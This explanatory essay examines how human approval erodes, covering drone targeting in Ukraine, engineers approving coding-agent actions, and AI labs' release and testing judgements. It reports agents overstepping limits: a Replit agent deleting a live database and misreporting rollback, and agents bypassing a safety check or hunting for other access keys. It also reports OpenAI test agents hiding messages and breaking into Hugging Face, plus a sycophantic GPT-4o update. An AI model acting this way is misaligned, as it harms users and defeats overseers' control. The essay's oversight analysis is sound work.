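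Human approval can also become a formality if people have too many targets to check properly. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, and people are supposed to validate them. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they cannot properly examine, and suggests treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign. Ukraine has not published its approval rates, so it is unclear whether staff are approving targets this way.

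### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The drone's operators had sent it to the petrol station, and Ukrainian investigators believe that its software was supposed to find the propane tanks there on its own. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded beside it.

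Meduza reports evidence that the drone was autonomous. It was one of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found small Nvidia computers made for robotics, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the drone that killed the three people held unencrypted data, including pictures of the terrain along the route and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack.

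The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody controlled the drones in flight. The account of how the drones chose targets is less certain because it relies on Ukrainian officials and experts. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

A person in the loop might not have saved them. Russian operators chose a petrol station in a city as the destination, and a pilot who agreed with that choice would probably have attacked the tanks too. The drone also seems to have failed at steering rather than at recognising its target. A pilot who saw people nearby could have called off the attack, but the designers had ruled that out by leaving off the antenna.

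Burak Oktenli makes a similar point about groups of drones in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). Engineers and commanders settle where a human decision fits when they design the system, long before the attack. Oktenli therefore wants the legal review of a new weapon to identify that decision for each mode of operation. Such a review of the Russian drone would have found no human decision after launch.

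The attack also puts pressure on Ukraine to abandon its custom of human approval. Jamming the control link doesn't affect a drone that flies without one, so Russia gains an advantage if its drones choose their own targets while Ukraine's wait for a pilot's approval.

### Optional approval in Britain

The same argument has reached Britain. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), a blog post quoting the Financial Times, reports that some officials now want that involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop. He added that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required" because its adversaries won't care about keeping one.

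The two halves of his statement are consistent if human approval is the normal practice and removing it is a rare exception. Whether approval remains a formal rule depends on who can make that exception. It does if a minister has to authorise the exception in writing for a particular operation. But if a unit under attack may decide for itself, approval becomes discretionary, and the exception could spread as self-defence claims did in Syria.

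### Carey's map of autonomy

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that armed forces should stop relying on human approval of each strike. Such approval requires a working communications link, time to decide and an operator who can give the decision enough attention, and he thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds is only formally endorsing the machine's judgement.

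He wants commanders to make their decisions earlier, when they have time to think. Testers would first certify how reliably each drone performs a particular task, such as finding and attacking artillery. Commanders would then divide a map of the battlefield into cells and set a maximum level of autonomy for each one, for a limited period. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a certified drone could choose its own targets. Near a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need a person's approval. The crew would load the map before launch, so the drone could follow it without a link to them. If the drone left the cell or the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

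Armies already do something similar with kill boxes, areas on a map where they allow attacks for a set time. Carey also expects drones to drift off course when they cannot use satellite navigation, and would not certify a drone for a cell too small for its likely error. If a drone may be 200 metres off course in any direction, for example, a one-kilometre-square cell needs a 200-metre margin inside every edge, which leaves a usable area of 600 by 600 metres, or 36% of the cell.

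The proposal would turn part of Ukraine's custom into a formal rule and a technical lock. Every cell would have an author, a rating and an expiry time, so an investigator could tell whether commanders had widened the limits openly. That is almost impossible when limits exist only as habit. A pilot whose video had failed could not extend a cell to reach one more target.

Commanders would still be under pressure, though. An officer who wants more strikes could classify a doubtful cell as empty, or renew yesterday's map without checking who has moved in. At Baghuz, Syrian fighters told the Americans that the area was clear of civilians when it was full of families. Under Carey's system, a similar mistake could expose everyone in the cell to every drone sent there until the period ended. Carey accepts that the hard part is getting the cells right and keeping them right as the battle moves.

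Certification is just as difficult. Bondar considers the problem of telling soldiers from civilians unsolved, so testers cannot honestly certify that a drone can do it. The proposal therefore works best where hardly any civilians remain. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a belt about 25 km deep on each side of the front, where drones make movement nearly suicidal. The proposal is unsuited to Zaporizhzhia or occupied Crimea, where many civilians still live.

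Geneva Call's guidelines partly match Carey's position. They recommend autonomous drones only where commanders know how many civilians are present. But they also call for someone to be able to intervene, and for a drone that loses its link to return, shut down or disable itself. Carey's drones would keep attacking after losing the link, because jamming is the reason for giving them autonomy.

Carey also exaggerates when he calls human approval of every strike "effectively dead". Chivers found at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control were still far more common than partly autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. Pilots using Bumblebee or Underdog still choose the target, though they cannot always stop the attack afterwards. Armed forces could let pilots keep choosing targets wherever the video lasts long enough, and use Carey's map only where it does not.

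### The UN decision of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years without agreeing on binding rules. On 21 November 2026, governments at a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

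Ukrainian units will have no agreed international text until late 2028, even if the experts finish on time. Until then, unless Kyiv issues its own rule, a pilot's choice of target will depend on the unit's custom and on what the drone's makers put in the next update.

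## Engineers who approve the actions of AI agents

A software engineer who works with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions a day, far more often than a drone pilot approves a strike. Most of the actions are harmless, and the engineer can usually turn off the approval requests. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published figures on how users' habits change over months, so any erosion is easier to measure here than in a drone unit or a targeting centre.

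### What an approval prompt asks

A coding agent is an AI model connected to a program that can act on a computer. The engineer types a task, such as fixing a bug. The model reads the relevant files and proposes a command, and the program runs it and passes back the result. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or the engineer interrupts. The commands can do almost anything the engineer's account can, including deleting files or changing a live database.

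According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Users can approve an action once, tell the program not to ask again about that kind of command, or start a session with no prompts by using a setting that has "dangerously" in its name. Two competing tools, Copilot and Cursor, offer a similar no-prompt mode, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks as the least secure of the available designs.

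Most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, so even an attentive engineer may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py. Approving the request authorises everything inside the script. Weak user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports the study examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

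The approval prompt is a technical lock on the agent, because the program will not run the command until somebody approves it. But the engineer can turn the prompt off, so for them it is a discretionary limit. Employers can narrow this choice with company-wide settings, though many leave much of it to the individual.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers on how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If employers commonly set limits according to the risk of the work, the kind of work should explain more. The survey therefore supports the view that these limits rest on individual discretion, although some of the variation between developers may still come from their employers'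 policies.

### Fewer prompts and fewer refusals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Part of this rise may come from heavy users who preferred automatic approval from the beginning, rather than from people changing their habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

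Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

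Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they still see, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that engineers aren't paying attention. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful engineer should approve those 97. A plan also gives engineers more to disagree with than a request to run tests. To find out whether they are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

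### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

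The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so engineers at work may do better. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most prompts with its checker. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline within a session, because it stayed the same throughout. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least carefully from the start.

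In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with agents' requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but people tend to overstate their diligence.

Practitioners in the interviews also described operational pressure. One said they had three hours to deliver something and decided to test and ship what the agent produced without reading any of it. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

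In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Someone who does this under deadline pressure may still have the permission in force months later.

### Habituation or learning

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks people who approve AI agents' actions will inevitably get worse at it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that he compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. He expects the approvers to go from doing a good job to an okay job and "pretty quickly" to a poor one.

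The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a related argument about organisations in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger applies Diane Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI output trigger consequential actions. He says these companies lower their guard because doing so worked last time, and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

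Brandwine also uses Vaughan's term, but the nurse in his example has an attention problem, which rest might relieve, just as rest improved hand-washing in hospitals. Rehberger describes a change in what people consider acceptable. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits Brandwine's account. The spread of standing permissions over several months fits Rehberger's better, because a rule in a settings file stays there after its author has rested.

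Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. A clean record is even less reassuring about these attacks than about accidents. Accidents happen at a roughly constant rate, so a long run without one is some evidence that the risk is low, but a long run without a successful attack may only mean that no attacker has tried yet.

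Anthropic's February study offers a more favourable reading. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. The company argues that someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

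The experiment with planted commands also gives this reading some support. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, an engineer who switches the prompts off loses a weak safeguard.

But most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have done so. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

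Engineers also have to interrupt an agent in time. An engineer has minutes to notice that an agent is taking the wrong approach to a bug, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it, so only requiring approval beforehand can prevent the deletion.

Wu and colleagues checked whether developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by being more careful elsewhere, and found no sign that they did. These developers generally approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were also not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Of these developers, 61% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the others.

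Of the respondents who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other respondents did for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of extra care among engineers who knew of problems or built safety-critical systems.

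### What code reviewers did over seven months

Reviewing an agent's finished code is a related task to approving its actions. When an agent completes a change to a shared project, it submits a pull request, and a person approves the change, comments on it or asks for corrections. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months of 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

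Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers comment on a line mostly to say what is wrong with it. Anyone who finds less to correct will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that all the main agents received updates that year, so their data show that reviewers' behavior changed but not whether the change was justified.

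An engineer may reasonably approve requests without reading them when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous. The engineer would meet a dangerous request about once every 50 working days, and reading every request for five seconds would take about seven hours for each dangerous one. That time is well spent if the command would wipe a customer database, but not if the engineer could restore the lost file in a minute. The habit becomes a problem when engineers form it on personal projects and bring it to production systems. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

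### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the working system, and had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

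He recovered the data with Replit's rollback function, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. Newspapers widely quoted messages in which the agent described its actions as a catastrophic failure and reported panicking. But a model's text about its own mistake is poor evidence of the cause, as the agent's wrong answer about the rollback illustrates.

Lemkin did not relax his code freeze, but he could not enforce it because it existed only as words in the conversation. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes him complaining a few days later that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted the complaint.

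The tool's speed in producing something that worked also put his own judgement under pressure, even though nobody was making him meet a deadline. The day before he discovered the deletion, he had called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and he kept using it after the agent had invented data and wiped the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In that mode, a user would not have to rely on the agent to follow an instruction not to make changes.

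### An inbox too large for the test

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Willison reproduces the messages Yue sent from her phone to stop it, which went from "Do not do that" to "STOP OPENCLAW" within two minutes while the deletions continued. She had to run to the computer where it was working.

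Yue attributed the failure to compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this step, and her instruction was lost. She was not certain that this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one.

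The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue first ran the agent on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it because it worked well there. But if compaction caused the deletions, the test inbox was too small to reveal the problem, no matter how long she ran the agent on it.

### Limits that the machine fails to keep

Yue and Lemkin both wanted the agent to ask first, and neither changed their mind. But they had expressed this limit as an instruction, which the model may lose, misread or fail to follow. An engineer who switches off approval prompts to save time, by contrast, removes a limit that the software would have enforced.

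Training, reminders or a company rule might persuade the engineer to leave the prompts on, but they would not have helped Yue, who works on AI safety and had given a clear order. She needed a check in the program around the model that would stop the model from deleting a message without her click, whatever had happened to the text of the conversation.

Even a working approval prompt may not keep an agent within the limits its user intended. One of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from OpenAI's agent, Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Brandwine describes the same tendency in an agent that decides to upgrade a database by deleting and recreating it. If the agent learns only that it lacks permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to delete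 it. Brandwine gets much better results when he also tells the agent why the action is forbidden.

Anthropic's internal incident log has similar examples. After a safety check blocked one agent from releasing software, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched the computer's settings for other access keys, which could have been meant for a different task. An engineer who had turned off approval prompts would not have seen either attempt until afterwards, and one who had left them on might have approved both, since each looks like an ordinary step in solving a problem.

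### What companies use instead

Companies are now asking people to make fewer decisions. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can act freely but cannot reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This protection depends on someone setting up the boundary correctly, and engineers have to open it whenever the agent needs the network.

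Another method is to have a second AI model approve the agent's actions. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a checker compares each risky action with a list of forbidden ones and with what the user asked for. The checker does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable reviewer, which Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes as a separate agent that takes over the final approval.

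In an early test, the checker let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action by hand.

The company later examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

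The new default is a revision rather than an erosion by the test of authority, examination and record, because Anthropic studied the risk, made a decision and published its reasons. Anthropic also benefits from the decision. It reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Its evidence would be stronger if someone without that interest repeated the experiment with the paid testers.

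Letting users write their own rules in advance is less promising. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that users' own rules blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or an automated reviewer. Participants set most rules to "ask", which postponed the decision to the busy moment the rules were meant to avoid, and then approved most of the overreaching actions.

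Brandwine told The Register, in an interview reported by The Next Web, that Amazon combines fixed rules against destructive actions with a maximum set of permissions for each agent, which the software narrows further for each task. Every agent also has its own identity, so the log records which agent acted and on behalf of which employee. That employee remains responsible for an outage the agent causes, even if they did not approve the command.

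Employers could also use such logs to see how their engineers' habits are changing, but the logs seem to be uncommon. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. In most of these workplaces, a manager would have to ask the engineers when they stopped reading prompts.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Unless an employer defines "high-stakes", each engineer has to decide which changes qualify, often with a deadline approaching.

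## Release and testing limits set by staff judgement in AI laboratories

Before a company decides how closely to watch an AI agent, the laboratory that built it has to decide whether the model is safe to release, how long to test it first, and how freely it may run on the laboratory's own computers. Written policies settle some of these questions, but the rest depends on what staff think of the model and whether the people in charge act on their opinion.

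OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT that spring. It ran automated tests, tried each update on a small number of users, and had experienced staff talk to the model, which it informally called "vibe checks". The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while the company used results on hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A tester who disliked how a model behaved could therefore delay its launch only by persuading whoever made the decision.

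Staff have even more room for judgement when a model runs only inside the laboratory. OpenAI, for example, switches off some safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests to measure everything a model can do. A model can be dangerous before anyone considers releasing it. In spring 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

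### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no launch test for it.

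OpenAI's automated tests and user trials gave favourable results, but its testers had misgivings that they could not quantify, much as Thiokol's engineers could not quantify their fear of the cold before the Challenger launch. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the tests and trials over the testers' "vibe checks".

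In OpenAI's account, the pressure to launch came from good results, which made a delay hard to justify. The account does not mention a deadline or a competitor. It is also easier to see afterwards that the testers were right. If testers feel that something is slightly off before most launches, and most launches go well, managers could reasonably discount that feeling. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that caused no trouble.

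The company then changed its release rules. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and other measurements look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. The formal rules now cover testers' unease, but someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch. They also apply only to launches, so they don't cover models the company never plans to release.

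### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Anthropic relied on staff opinion more openly in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its safety policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would need a certain level of security and a written case identifying the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

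Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of the company's automated tests for them to show that the model was below the threshold. In one test, the model made a piece of code run 427 times faster, exceeding the bar of 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

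The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had either judged the model against a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about it on reflection. The system card gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

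METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems with this method. One of the five had never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so the accurate count was 15 people who thought it probably was and one who had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its risk report.

The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would still have found that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

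METR thought the wording might have influenced the answers too. One table asked staff about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could also have made the result more reassuring. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on these people, but it saw only summaries of the conversations with them.

A sample of 16 is also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had answered "unlikely", up to 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

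Anthropic's conclusion was still probably right. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic admitted that the case was weaker than for any earlier model. As a precaution, it prepared a report on the risk of sabotage, and it already had the required security. A different survey result would therefore have changed little about the safeguards.

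The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought other laboratories' systems were worse, but he was still alarmed that the company had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

According to the system card, staff "under time pressure" had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The engineers who approve agents' commands without reading them have the same habit, but here it could affect the tests meant to show whether a model is dangerous.

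### From "not yet" to "met"

By summer 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its policy, dropping an earlier commitment to pause, and was using a different threshold for AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did during the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

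To apply the "twice as fast" threshold, staff have to choose a period for comparison, estimate the current rate and decide how much of the difference is due to AI. They also have to make a forecast, because the threshold uses the word "expects". The threshold therefore leaves them much of the judgement that an open standard would, even though it looks precise.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both this report and the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used one of the report's indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, which most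 readers would call a factor of two. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate, but it hid how close to two staff thought the figure was.

METR published two assessments on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The other examined the pace of research in October. AP (2026) summarised it as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

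In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company said it had done so. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

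The sequence shows how much the date a written threshold takes effect depends on the company's judgement. Careful readers of the same evidence could have dated the crossing to either July or November. The sequence is not evidence that staff gradually relaxed a standard, because the February and November thresholds measure different things and the models improved a great deal in between.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

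Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this and did not know about it for a week. Its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the earliest of these to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents through an unintended channel and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which the staff who responded traced to a cybersecurity test. They again found agents exchanging messages and using an internal service to move around the network. OpenAI reported that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

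On 5 July, after that service crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not realise at the time that the agents had set up a message board, or why it mattered. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the tests resumed.

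Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the evidence that its agents were responsible.

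It is unclear who had the authority to stop the tests in June. The on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI has not said who received it or whether those staff could have ended the run themselves. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this had been uncertain. Stopping was technically possible, since responders began shutting the tests down on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert.

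OpenAI has also not explained why the on-call staff saw no need to stop. They may have been busy, or reluctant to interrupt research. They may also have become used to agents misbehaving, since OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem. That would be what Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, but the published evidence does not establish it. The evidence for a failure of communication is stronger. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know what this meant. Similarly, NASA's layers of administration kept concerns about the O-rings from being passed on.

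The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they should have.

### What OpenAI made mandatory

OpenAI replaced some of this discretion with rules. Several concern chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Another AI model can read this text and alert staff if it finds signs of cheating or an attempt to escape.

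| Decision | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to monitor a model's chain-of-thought | Covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests | Required whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests |
| What to do after a severe alert | On-call staff judged whether stopping was necessary | Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
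| Who may stop or restart a run | Apparently unclear | OpenAI promised clearer rules and was still working on them in August |

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. In June the test continued because nobody had decided that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, an activity stops unless someone can show that the alert is mistaken. NASA's managers had placed the burden on the other side when they expected Thiokol to show that launching was unsafe. The on-call staff of 27 June could not have shown that their alert was false, because they had confirmed what the agents were doing, so they would have been expected to pause the test if the alert counted as severe.

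This rule still depends on people following it. A responder could leave a test running because the alert seems trivial, or declare an alert a false positive too quickly after dozens of false alarms. OpenAI is therefore building software to enforce the rule by automatically ending a test if nobody answers the alert.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company was looking back at a known incident after improving its methods for spotting this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

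The company also paused some training. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold while staff gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, so it was again relying on its own judgement to decide when to resume. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest public model. It is unclear whether this was the run that had been on hold.

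### A rule broken by accident

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models write down their actual plans. A model penalised in training for writing that it intended to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down. OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid rewarding or punishing the chain-of-thought itself. In May 2026 the company disclosed that some training runs had accidentally broken this policy.

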